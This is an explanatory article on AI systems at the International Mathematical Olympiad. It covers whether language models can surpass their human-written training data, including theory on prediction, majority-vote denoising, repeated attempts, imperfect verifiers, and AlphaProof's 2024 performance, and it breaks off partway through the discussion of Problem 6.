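# Olympiad mathematics as a test of whether AI models can exceed their human-written training data

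## The Olympiad and the question about training data

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship in mathematics for secondary-school students. It has also served as a test of artificial intelligence since 2024, when AI systems scored in the silver-medal range. They reached gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026. These systems are usually built around a language model, a program that learns by predicting text, most of it written by people. The scores therefore bear on whether a program that learns mathematics from human writing can do mathematics better than the people who wrote the text. The answer depends heavily on what "better" means and on whether a score came from a single attempt or one selected from thousands.

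### The contest

Seven countries took part in the first IMO, in Romania in 1959. The 2026 IMO in Shanghai had 666 contestants on 117 teams, both records according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Each country sends up to six students who are under 20 and not yet at university. They get three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. IMO's *Regulations* (2025) allow only writing and drawing instruments in the room. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory.

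Participating countries propose the problems, each with a solution. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders picks the final six. According to the IMO, the problems are meant to run from easiest to hardest in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so each day ends with its hardest problem. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Full marks require a complete proof, but partial progress can earn partial credit.

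Roughly half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so the cutoffs change with each year's scores. IMO's *Results* show that gold required 24 points in 2021 and 35 in 2025. In 1987 it required all 42. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) give that year's cutoffs as 29 for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. Since 2015 the jury has voted on the numbers of medals without seeing the corresponding scores, which Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, explains as a guard against self-interested voting. Because a gold medal depends on rank among that year's teenage contestants, it does not represent a fixed level of mathematical achievement.

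The usual reference for the difficulty of single problems is a scale by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025), Chen rates problems in steps of 5, in practice from 5 (very easy for an IMO problem) to 50 ("brutal"). A member of a top country's team might conceivably struggle with a problem rated 25. At 40, no country should get full marks from its whole team, and at 50, perhaps fewer than five contestants in the world find a solution. The table lists Chen's ratings for two contests with the gold cutoffs. The 2025 ratings are as reported in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

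| Year | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Gold cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 40 | 29 |
| 2025 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 35 |

In 2024 the gold cutoff was 29 points. The four easiest problems were worth 28, so a gold medallist needed at least one point on a problem rated 40 or above for difficulty. In 2025 the cutoff was higher, at 35 points, but gold was easier to reach because complete solutions to five problems, all rated 25 or below, were enough.

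Chen warns that the ratings are personal opinion, and they don't always match contestants' scores. Two problems from 2017 are both rated 40, yet the average score was 2.304 on one and 0.042 on the other. Chen explains that the first took up everyone's time and had a generous marking scheme, and that many students solve the second when they get it on its own. By January 2024 Chen regretted the scale, partly because of how students argued over it, and said so in *MOHS was a mistake*, a blog post written as vEnhance (2024). There is also no reason to expect a scale built around trained teenagers to fit AI models. Problem 1 of 2025 is rated 5, but Epoch AI notes that no publicly available model had solved it in the tests run just after the contest. The experimental models that did solve it needed paragraphs of algebra to show that deleting one side line from a triangle of points leaves a smaller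 triangle of the same kind, which a human sees at a glance.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters θ (the numbers inside it) so as to lower the quantity

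L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token that actually stands at position t. Each term is large when the model gave the real next token a low probability. On average the sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which writers really continue. Suppose that 30% of the authors who reach a certain point in an argument make the same mistake there. The ideal predictor then puts 30% on the mistake as well, because L rewards a match with the text and is indifferent to whether the text is true.

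In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be an answer key, a proof-checking program or another model. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes this loop for AlphaProof, one of the two systems behind the silver-level score. AlphaProof searched for proofs, and each proof that passed the checker strengthened its language model for harder problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits this self-generated experience with taking AlphaProof past earlier methods that learned from fixed datasets. Human writing still contributed, since the language model had been through the prediction stage and the practice problems began as about a million problems in ordinary language.

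The program that runs the model usually writes an answer by drawing the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating until the answer ends. One complete answer is called an attempt, or sample. Two attempts at the same problem can differ at an early token and end up with different strategies, one of which works. A model therefore has a pass rate on each problem, which is the probability that a single attempt is correct. One attempt is poor evidence of the pass rate.

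Repeated attempts can also raise the score itself. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts is correct, called coverage, is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Coverage becomes a score only if a person or program can pick out a correct attempt to submit, which is called selection. This is legitimate, since human contestants also discard bad ideas before writing up a good one. But the mark for a correct solution doesn't show whether the model succeeds nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

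### Ordinary proofs and formal proofs

The difficulty of selection depends on the language of the proof. A natural-language proof is ordinary mathematical prose, and a person or a model has to read and judge it. For example, this natural-language proof shows that a multiple of an even number is even: let n = 2k; then mn = 2(mk), so mn is even.

A formal proof puts the same argument into a language with rules strict enough for a small program to check every step. In Lean, the language that matters most for AI mathematics, the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* states the fact like this:

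`example : ∀ m n : nat, even n → even (m * n) :=`

The symbols say that for all natural numbers m and n, if n is even then so is m times n. One further line proves it:

`by { rintros m n ⟨k, hk⟩, use m * k, rw hk, ring }`

The commands use the assumption to get a number k with n = 2k, give mk as half of mn, substitute 2k for n, and leave the remaining algebra to an automatic routine. If any command fails, the checker rejects the proof. Lean's official handbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, describes the standard: every step must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms.

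This guarantee of correctness is very useful for a program that makes many attempts, because a wrong proof wastes only computing time. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, that AI systems reliant on human data typically lack it. But people have written very little mathematics in formal languages. Google DeepMind says there is orders of magnitude more natural-language data, but that models working in prose can produce plausible steps that are false. Problems also have to be translated into a formal language, which people did by hand for the 2024 contest. The 2025 system in the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* skipped translation and wrote its proofs in prose from the official problem statements, as contestants do. An OpenAI researcher there calls such proofs,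 which often run to several pages, hard to verify.

### The author ceiling

The author ceiling is the hypothesis that a model trained to predict human text cannot do better than the people who wrote it. The argument for it follows from the formula above. A perfect predictor would imitate good and bad authors in proportion to how often they appear in the data, and an imitator has no evident way to do better than the people it imitates. As stated, the argument covers only the prediction stage of training. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not those people would have written them, so extending the argument to it would require extra premises.

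The hypothesis is also vaguer than it looks, because "do better" can mean at least four things: a model might outperform the typical author in its data, outperform every author in it, solve a problem that is absent from the data, or solve one that no human has solved. People easily confuse these meanings, and an Olympiad is a good test of some but useless for others.

The Olympiad can easily test whether a model is better at mathematics than the typical author of its training data, and that standard is fairly low. In 2026 just over half the contestants reached the bronze cutoff of 16 points, even though each country sends only its best few students. The average person who writes about mathematics online would probably do worse under the same conditions. So a gold-level score, or even a silver one, is strong evidence that a model can exceed the typical author. The comparison is a little unfair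 to the authors, who wrote with books at hand and no time limit.

It is harder to show that a machine has beaten every single author, because the maximum score is 42. Two Americans and at least one Briton had full marks in 2026, so a machine with full marks would only tie with them. In some years no contestant gets full marks, and a machine that did would beat the whole field. It still would not have beaten every author, since the people who proposed the six problems had each solved their own, without a time limit. In such a year, there may be no single person who could solve all six, but the contest cannot check this among adults.

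### Fresh problems and familiar ideas

The Olympiad is best at testing whether a model can solve a problem that is absent from its training data. Any mathematics test for AI risks contamination, which occurs when a test problem or its solution is in the training data, so that a model can score by recall. The IMO's rules reduce this risk, though they were not written with AI in mind. Proposals should be new and must not have appeared in any other competition, the shortlist stays secret until the end of the following year's contest, and team leaders must report any shortlisted problem that they or their team already know. If developers finished training a model before the contest, the papers cannot be in its training data.

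*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough measure of how much scores rise when these protections lapse. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American qualifying exam with numerical answers. The 2024 problems had been online long enough to enter training data. To adjust for differences in difficulty between the two years, the study used human results, expecting a model that scored at a given human percentile in 2025 to score at the same percentile in 2024. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than expected on the 2024 exam, and one scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller on the HMMT, a less prominent university-run tournament. The natural explanation is that models recalled material from their training data, which makes scores on old Olympiads hard to interpret.

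New competition problems can still resemble older ones, though. The same researchers searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found similar ones for 8 of the 30 on the AIME and 1 of the 30 on the HMMT. These were mostly easy problems and did not change the overall results. IMO problems go through stricter vetting, but the jury looks for known problems and can reject only those its members recognise, so a new problem based on a known idea can still get through.

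That matters because finding the idea is often most of the work in an olympiad problem. Chen quotes the problem-setter Arthur Engel as saying that a related problem met in training can make an impossible problem trivial. Chen's own example is the first problem of 2005, which someone who had seen the solution to a certain US problem could solve at once. The sixth problem of 2007 is more awkward for testing AI. Its difficulty rating of 50 assumes that contestants have never met a theorem called the combinatorial Nullstellensatz. A model that has read much of the mathematical literature has almost certainly met it, so the rating may mean very little for that model.

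The 2025 solutions are consistent with this. Epoch AI reviewed the five problems that the gold-level models solved and found that on three of them the machine proofs took the straightforward approach that human solvers also take. Problem 3, rated the hardest of the five, is more or less solved by substituting prime numbers into the given condition. This is not cheating, and contestants also train on old problems, some for thousands of hours. Solving a new Olympiad problem can show that a model combines and adapts known techniques in a case it has not seen. That is more than recall, but whether it counts as exceeding the training data depends partly on what one means by "exceeding".

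The Olympiad can't test the fourth possibility, solving what no human has solved, because every problem is proposed with a solution. The closest a model can come in a contest is a new proof of a known result, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that AlphaProof sometimes finds proofs unlike the known human ones. Research problems also differ in scale. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares the Olympiad's nine hours with the nine years that a problem at the frontier can take. A researcher starting on such a problem also can't be sure, as an Olympiad contestant can, that it has a short solution, or any solution at all.

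## Theory: how a model's output can surpass the people it learned from

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. The case that a model cannot surpass the people who wrote its training data assumes that it does not.

### Prediction can be harder than writing

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Anyone can write such a list by picking primes and multiplying them. But a program predicting the text has to factor each product to predict the primes that follow, which is far harder than multiplying when the primes are large.

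Ordinary writing has milder versions of the same asymmetry. A scientist reports a result after seeing it, while a predictor has to work it out from the description of the experiment. A writer can spend hours on a passage, but the model has only a small, fixed number of computing steps for each token. Even human error can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows a person well enough to reproduce their characteristic mistakes on stage without being equally prone to them herself.

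Predicting the text of a mathematical proof can be harder than writing it down. A proof may open with an unexplained substitution that took its author weeks to find. The author knew that it worked when writing the line, but a very good predictor would have to infer from the theorem alone that such a substitution was likely.

So the training objective goes on rewarding improvement beyond the human level, though a model may never get there. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that we can infer little about the loss a particular system can reach from the lowest possible value of the loss function (the quantity that training reduces, L in the formula given earlier). A model that can't factor large numbers will spread its probability over many candidates and do badly on lines that require factoring, but this will barely raise its average loss over the whole web. Another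 commenter replied that the essay was only about what training rewards. That seems right, but it leaves only the fairly modest claim that human authorship alone doesn't cap a predictor's ability.

A model can also have an ability without showing it. Given the first half of a weak student's solution, a perfect predictor would continue as a weak student probably would, no matter how much mathematics it could do.

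Measurements from late 2026 suggest that this second gap matters in practice. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes most other AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Yet models of similar predictive skill can perform very differently. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same loss after the prediction stage but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this loss describes the raw model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

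The same pattern holds over a longer period. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the prediction loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after the prediction stage. OpenAI's Olympiad gold came in those years. Some of the flatness could be a measurement artefact, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and had changed how its models divide text into tokens. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found something similar in models that anyone can download. Among those trained to reason at length, capability at a fixed level of predictive skill rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

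### Averaging out the authors' errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model trained only to predict can outperform everyone who produced its data. They first proved a version of the author ceiling.

In their setting there are k experts. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i chooses output y with probability f_i(y|x). A randomly chosen expert answers each input in the training data, and a reward r(x, y) measures how good an answer is. The learner is ideal, with unlimited data and no restriction on what it can represent, so it learns the average of the experts exactly:

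f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x).

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as achieving a higher expected reward than the best single expert over some set of test inputs. If the model draws its answers from f̄, its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's.

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because an "expert" here is a distribution of text rather than a person sitting an exam. Whoever wrote the list of primes counts as an expert who factors every product correctly, even if they couldn't factor any of them without knowing the answer. In that case, a predictor that matched the list would do something its writer couldn't. Likewise, mathematicians have published many proofs they could not have found in four and a half hours.

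The ceiling in the theorem also depends on how the program draws its answers. Most language models have a setting called temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches 0 the program almost always picks the most likely option.

Suppose three chess players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one, so each gets two out of three right. A model trained on all three players gives the right move a probability of 2/3 in every position, so at temperature τ = 1 it does no better than they do. At τ = 0.5 the odds of the right move rise from 2:1 to 4:1, and at τ = 0.1 they are 1,024:1. The model then plays almost perfectly, because low temperature acts as a majority vote among the players and no two of them made the same mistake.

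If two of the three players make the same blunder, the vote selects it. The blunder then has a probability of 2/3, and at a low temperature the model makes it nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, a model transcends at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most likely output would beat the best expert.

Random errors satisfy the condition easily, even when there is only one expert. For example, a player with 30 legal moves might pick one at random 90% of the time and otherwise play the best move. The best move then has a probability of 13%, against 3% for each of the others. A model that learned these probabilities exactly and always chose the most likely move would play perfectly, even though the player it learned from chose the best move only about one time in eight. Real mistakes are rarely this random, because many players fall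 for the same trap.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory using a database of about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained small models to predict the written record of a game, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They did not give the models a board or the rules. To estimate each model's rating, they had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

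| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's result at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1450 to 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | did not exceed 1500 |

The first two models exceeded the cap only at low temperatures. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. For the model with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

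The gain shrank as the players got stronger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' moves were also less varied in positions common enough to compare. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it is discouraging for anyone hoping to surpass the best mathematicians by averaging their work. The researchers also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

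### Combining what different authors know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill denoising, the model removes its sources' errors. In skill selection, it draws on whichever author knows the subject. In skill generalization, it combines knowledge that no single author has.

To control what each simulated expert knew, one study used a network of facts about fictional people and places. The experts wrote sentences of the form "The [relation] of [entity] is [entity]", with varying accuracy. In the denoising experiment, each expert could be wrong about most facts, but their errors were independent. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model trained on their sentences answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to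 the experts' own.

Skill selection can work even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that people write more about what they know. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0.

Here r_x(f_a) is how well expert a does on question x, g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a, and E is the average over test questions. On average, experts who do better on a question must also be more likely to have written about it. The ceiling theorem does not apply here, because it gave every expert the same weight on every question. In the experiment, a model trained on experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts could reach near-perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own subjects. Advanced mathematics probably meets this condition fairly well,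 since people who know no algebraic number theory seldom write about it.

For skill generalization, the researchers asked questions that required two facts from different experts. A real-world equivalent would be asking for the capital of the country where someone was born, when one expert knows the country and another knows its capital. The model had learned almost all of the single facts and had seen 80,000 two-fact combinations, each from within one expert's knowledge. It got 34% on new combinations across experts, compared with 20% for guessing from simple patterns. Adding varied phrasings of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%.

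Accuracy improved much more, to over 60%, when the model wrote down the intermediate fact before answering, a technique called chain of thought. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns a problem of generalization into one of selection, because each written step requires only a fact that some expert knew.

None of the three mechanisms obviously produces an Olympiad proof. The formal accounts of denoising and selection assume that test questions also occur in the training data, and new Olympiad problems should not. Denoising and selection could still make individual steps more reliable, which can matter a lot in a long proof. If a proof has 30 steps and each is right 90% of the time, the whole proof is right about 4% of the time. If each step is right 99% of the time, that rises to about 74%.

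Skill generalization comes closest to what Olympiad problems require, since many solutions combine known facts in a new way. But the two-fact questions specified which relations to follow and in what order, while an Olympiad contestant has to discover which facts to combine. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a model learns to find proofs from prediction alone.

Chain of thought may be a more promising route, because each step resembles something in the training data while the complete argument does not. This would explain the gold-level solutions of 2025 that took the straightforward approach, but not a proof that required a wholly new technique. Abreu and colleagues call finding such a technique "skill discovery" and say that their framework doesn't capture it.

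### What repeated attempts can achieve

A model that can combine familiar steps may still find the right combination only rarely. If its pass rate on a problem is p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Pass rate p | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 128 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
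| 1% | 1% | 15% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.013% | 1% |

A model with a 1% pass rate on a problem has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts. A model with a pass rate of one in a million will almost always fail in 128 attempts and would need about 1.3 million to reach the same 72%. If the pass rate is zero, no number of attempts will help. Repetition therefore helps most when the model already solves the problem occasionally.

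The formula applies to one problem at a time, so plugging in an average pass rate can be very misleading. Suppose two models each average 1% over 100 problems. One has a 1% pass rate on every problem, so with 128 attempts per problem it should produce a correct solution to about 72 of them. The other always solves one problem and never solves the rest, so it still solves only one.

Repeated attempts also need the randomness that denoising removes. At temperature 0 the model should write the same answer every time, so 128 attempts are no more likely to include a correct proof than one. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied but worse on average. The best temperature for a single attempt may therefore be a poor one for a large search.

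### The effect of an imperfect verifier

To select a correct attempt, a system needs a verifier to judge proofs during the search. The verifier may be a proof-checking program or a language model. A common method, best-of-n, generates n attempts and submits the one the verifier ranks highest.

An incorrect proof that passes the verifier is a false accept. When correct proofs are rare, even a low rate of false accepts can make most accepted proofs incorrect. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 20% of correct proofs and 1% of incorrect ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are correct, and 20 of those pass. Of the 9,900 incorrect attempts, 99 pass. Only 20 of the 119 accepted proofs, or about 17%, are correct.

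In general, if the verifier accepts correct proofs with probability a and incorrect ones with probability b, the correct share of accepted proofs is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This expression doesn't depend on the number of attempts. More attempts make it likelier that at least one proof is accepted, but in this example a system that submits a randomly chosen accepted proof will never be right more than 17% of the time. Coverage approaches 100% as attempts increase, so the system may have plenty of correct proofs and still submit a wrong one.

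With no false accepts, b is zero and every accepted proof is correct. The verifier in the example would still reject four out of five correct proofs, which lowers the effective pass rate from 1% to 0.2%. Reaching a 72% chance of an accepted proof would then take about 640 attempts instead of 128. Extra computing power can make up for these rejections, but it can't make up for false accepts in the same way. A formal proof checker avoids false accepts if the formal statement matches the original problem.

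A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be useless for hard ones. If it is 20 times as likely to accept a correct proof as an incorrect one, acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 20. That turns odds of 1:99 into 20:99. But if only one attempt in a million is correct, the odds after acceptance are still roughly 1:50,000. Correct attempts become rarer as problems get harder, so the verifier has to improve to keep the accepted proofs equally reliable.

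Checking each proof twice helps if the two checks make independent errors. In the original example, the odds that a proof is correct would then improve by a factor of 400, and about 80% of the proofs that pass both checks would be correct. But a language model may miss the same subtle gap each time it reads a proof. In that case the second check adds very little, just as a vote doesn't help when two chess players make the same blunder.

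A vote can replace the verifier when a problem has a short numerical answer. The system takes the most common answer among its attempts. This can work even if only 10% of attempts are correct, as long as no single wrong answer reaches 10%. It fails when the same wrong answer comes up more often than the correct one. Complete proofs are harder to put to a vote, because two correct proofs can look quite different, and a valid proof and an invalid one can reach the same conclusion.

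### Searching one step at a time

The coverage formula assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. A system that keeps partial progress can need far fewer tries. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model has a one-in-four chance of getting each next step right. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. If a reliable checker judges each step, the program can keep the correct steps and retry the others. Each step then takes four tries on average, and the whole proof takes about 40.

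The improvement comes from conditioning each new step on steps that have already passed a check. The model in this example would almost never write the whole proof in one attempt, but the system finds it quickly. The model's pass rate on complete proofs can therefore greatly understate what it can do in a stepwise search.

Real searches are less efficient than this because a valid step may be useless. A proof checker can confirm that an equation follows from the previous one, but not that it helps complete the proof. The program therefore has to pursue several lines of argument and estimate which is most promising. With a fallible checker, errors also accumulate. If each accepted step has a 95% chance of being sound, a ten-step proof has about a 60% chance of being sound throughout.

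Revision is another way to build on earlier work. The model writes a complete draft, a verifier lists its faults, and the model uses both to write a new draft. The new draft may be much more likely to be correct than a fresh attempt, since the model can keep what worked, but it may be less likely if the criticism is wrong or the model persists with a hopeless approach. No general formula predicts the benefit of revision, so it has to be measured.

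A single attempt can include some of the same searching. A model reasoning at length may try an idea, find a contradiction and return to an earlier point before giving its final answer, so the number of attempts doesn't fully measure how much it searched.

### Does selection add anything?

One objection is that selection adds nothing, because the model could already produce the answer. This is right in a narrow sense. When a system only chooses among independent attempts, the model wrote the submitted proof, and choosing it doesn't make the model more likely to succeed on its next attempt.

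But "could already produce" is far too weak a standard. A language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so in principle it could write any proof. A program that picks tokens at random could too, so by the objection's standard it has the same mathematical ability as a gold medallist. Yet with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular 1,000-token proof is 1 in 10^5000.

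They differ in the size of p. By picking out the successes, a perfect verifier contributes log₂(1/p) bits of information, which is about 7 bits if p is 1% and 20 bits if p is one in a million. To get a proof from random tokens, it would have to contribute thousands of bits, even allowing for the many ways to word a correct proof. So when p is 1% or one in a million, the model has done nearly all the work of narrowing down the possibilities. A mechanical checker also doesn't suggest any ideas, so the ideas in a selected proof came from the model.

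If a selected proof solves a problem that none of the people the model learned from could solve, the system has exceeded them on that problem, however many attempts it took. The proof is still poor evidence of reliability. Developers can also train the model further on selected proofs, which may raise p, its success rate on a single attempt.

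## Search with a mechanical proof checker: AlphaProof and its successors

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that solved three of the six IMO problems in 2024, learned in a loop from its own Lean-checked proofs. DeepMind trained it this way for weeks before the contest and then, more unusually, again on the contest problems.

### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate AlphaProof's million practice problems into Lean. The announcement gave few technical details, but Wieser (2024) answered questions in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum. Another participant, Jason Rute, summarised a talk by David Silver, an adviser to the project. According to that summary, the model translated each problem in many different ways. The total given in the discussion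 is about 100 million formal problems.

A translator working at that scale makes mistakes, but they do little harm in training. For example, it might drop the word "positive" from a theorem about positive integers, making the Lean version false. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can still learn from a valid disproof of the false version. In a contest, the same mistake would leave the system solving the wrong problem.

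AlphaProof searches for a proof of a formal problem one command at a time. While the proof is unfinished, Lean keeps a goal state, which lists the available assumptions and the statements left to prove. In the earlier proof that a multiple of an even number is even, the first command adds the assumption n = 2k and leaves the goal that mn is even. The second specifies mk as half of mn, which leaves only the equation mn = 2(mk) to prove. Silver describes the search as moving from one goal state to another by choosing commands, much as a chess program moves between positions.

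The search algorithm is AlphaZero, which DeepMind had earlier used to master chess, shogi and Go. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how promising the resulting positions are. The program follows the better-looking moves for a few steps, then uses what it finds to decide where to look next. Lean supplies the rules of the game. It returns an error if a command doesn't apply, and the proof is finished when no goals remain.

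A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but a Lean command can contain any expression, so a program searching for a proof can't list the options and rate each one. Rute noted that earlier provers dealt with this by trying only the commands their network generated. If the network never generates the crucial step, such a search can't find it. Training on verified proofs therefore improves both the range of steps the search covers and the order in which it tries them.

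### Learning during the contest

To solve a contest problem, AlphaProof generated variations of it, tried to prove or disprove them, and trained on its successes until it could solve the original. Problem 6 is about an unknown function, so one natural variation would assume that the function sends 0 to 0, and another would ask only for a proof that it never takes the same value twice.

Participants in the discussion that Wieser started were puzzled at first about how this could work, since a system rewarded for finished proofs seems to have nothing to learn from until it finds one. Rute suggested that it could learn from failed commands and from the parts of the problem it manages to prove, and that variations would provide even more varied feedback. The system may be able to prove an easier variation when it can't prove the original.

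The pass rate changes as this search goes on, so the coverage formula for plain sampling, which assumes a fixed rate, doesn't apply. As an invented example, suppose a prover has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt. With 10,000 attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 1%. Now suppose it spends half of those attempts on variations of the problem, and what it learns raises its pass rate on the original to one in a thousand. Its chance of at least one success in the remaining 5,000 attempts is then about 99%. The benefit depends entirely on whether practice on the variations transfers to the original.

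It also differs from ordinary training because the practice material came from the test problem itself. Nobody gave the system a solution or a hint, so this was not contamination in the usual sense. The only outside information it received was Lean's check of its attempts. But the system trained for a single problem, and there is no particular reason to expect that training to help much with the next one.

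DeepMind's announcement doesn't include a score for AlphaProof without this step. Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, suggested in a 2025 talk that the step was crucial. That makes the 2024 result hard to interpret as a measure of a model's ability, because the network changed between starting on a hard problem and proving it. Contestants also learn from easier cases as they work, but they have an afternoon at most to do so.

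### The 2024 result

AlphaProof shared the work with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. The difficulty ratings in the table are Evan Chen's.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | 25 | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 45 | Neither |
| 4 | Geometry | 10 | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | 35 | Neither |
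| 6 | Algebra | 40 | AlphaProof |

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the IMO's rules. All four received full marks, for a total of 28 out of 42. Gold required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Hubert said the team let AlphaProof run for an extra day on Problem 3 because it seemed close to a partial result that might have earned the missing point, but it made no further progress.

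The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Contestants have nine hours for all six. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician prominent in the Lean community, asked in the forum discussion whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem, since the students would also have solved far more with that much time. Gowers had the same reservation. If anything, comparing elapsed time understates the difference, because a company can run many computers in parallel, and DeepMind didn't say in the announcement how many it used.

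AlphaGeometry 2 was much faster, solving Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. It combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that uses the rules of geometry to deduce everything that follows from a diagram. When the engine cannot complete the proof, the model adds something to the diagram, such as a point, and the engine runs again. On Problem 4, the model added a point E that made a right angle with two corners of the triangle, which created several pairs of similar triangles for the engine to use. Chen's (2024) human solution in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* also begins by adding a point, though a different one.

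*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that the system solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for its predecessor and better than an average gold medallist. However, the system's formal language may not be able to express all of these problems. Myers noted on the forum that it could not state problems with inequalities or a variable number of points.

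Both failures were in combinatorics. Problem 5 is the more instructive, because people found it easier than Problem 6. A snail has to cross from the top to the bottom of a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. Each time the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top, remembering what it has seen. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees the snail gets across.

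The answer is three, and most of the strategy takes only a few sentences to explain. On the first attempt, the snail walks along the second row until it meets the monster there. If that monster isn't at the edge, the snail can go around it on the left or the right, step into the cell directly beneath it, and go straight down, since that column has no other monster. The third row has only one monster, so it can block only one of the two ways around. If the first monster is at the edge, the snail follows a staircase-shaped path instead.

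Problem 5 is hard even to state in Lean. A strategy becomes a function that takes everything the snail has learned and returns its next path, and the statement has to cover every possible arrangement of monsters. DeepMind's staff took more than a day to write the statement. Myers later wrote a complete Lean proof of Problem 5, which was longer than any IMO solution then in the two main Lean collections, and his proof of Problem 3 was longer still. AlphaProof may have failed at combinatorics because the formal proofs are long rather than because the ideas are deep, but two problems are too few to tell.

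### Problem 6

Only five contestants solved Problem 6, which makes AlphaProof's solution the most impressive part of the result. The problem is about functions f that turn rational numbers (fractions) into rational numbers. For every pair x and y, at least one of these equations must hold:

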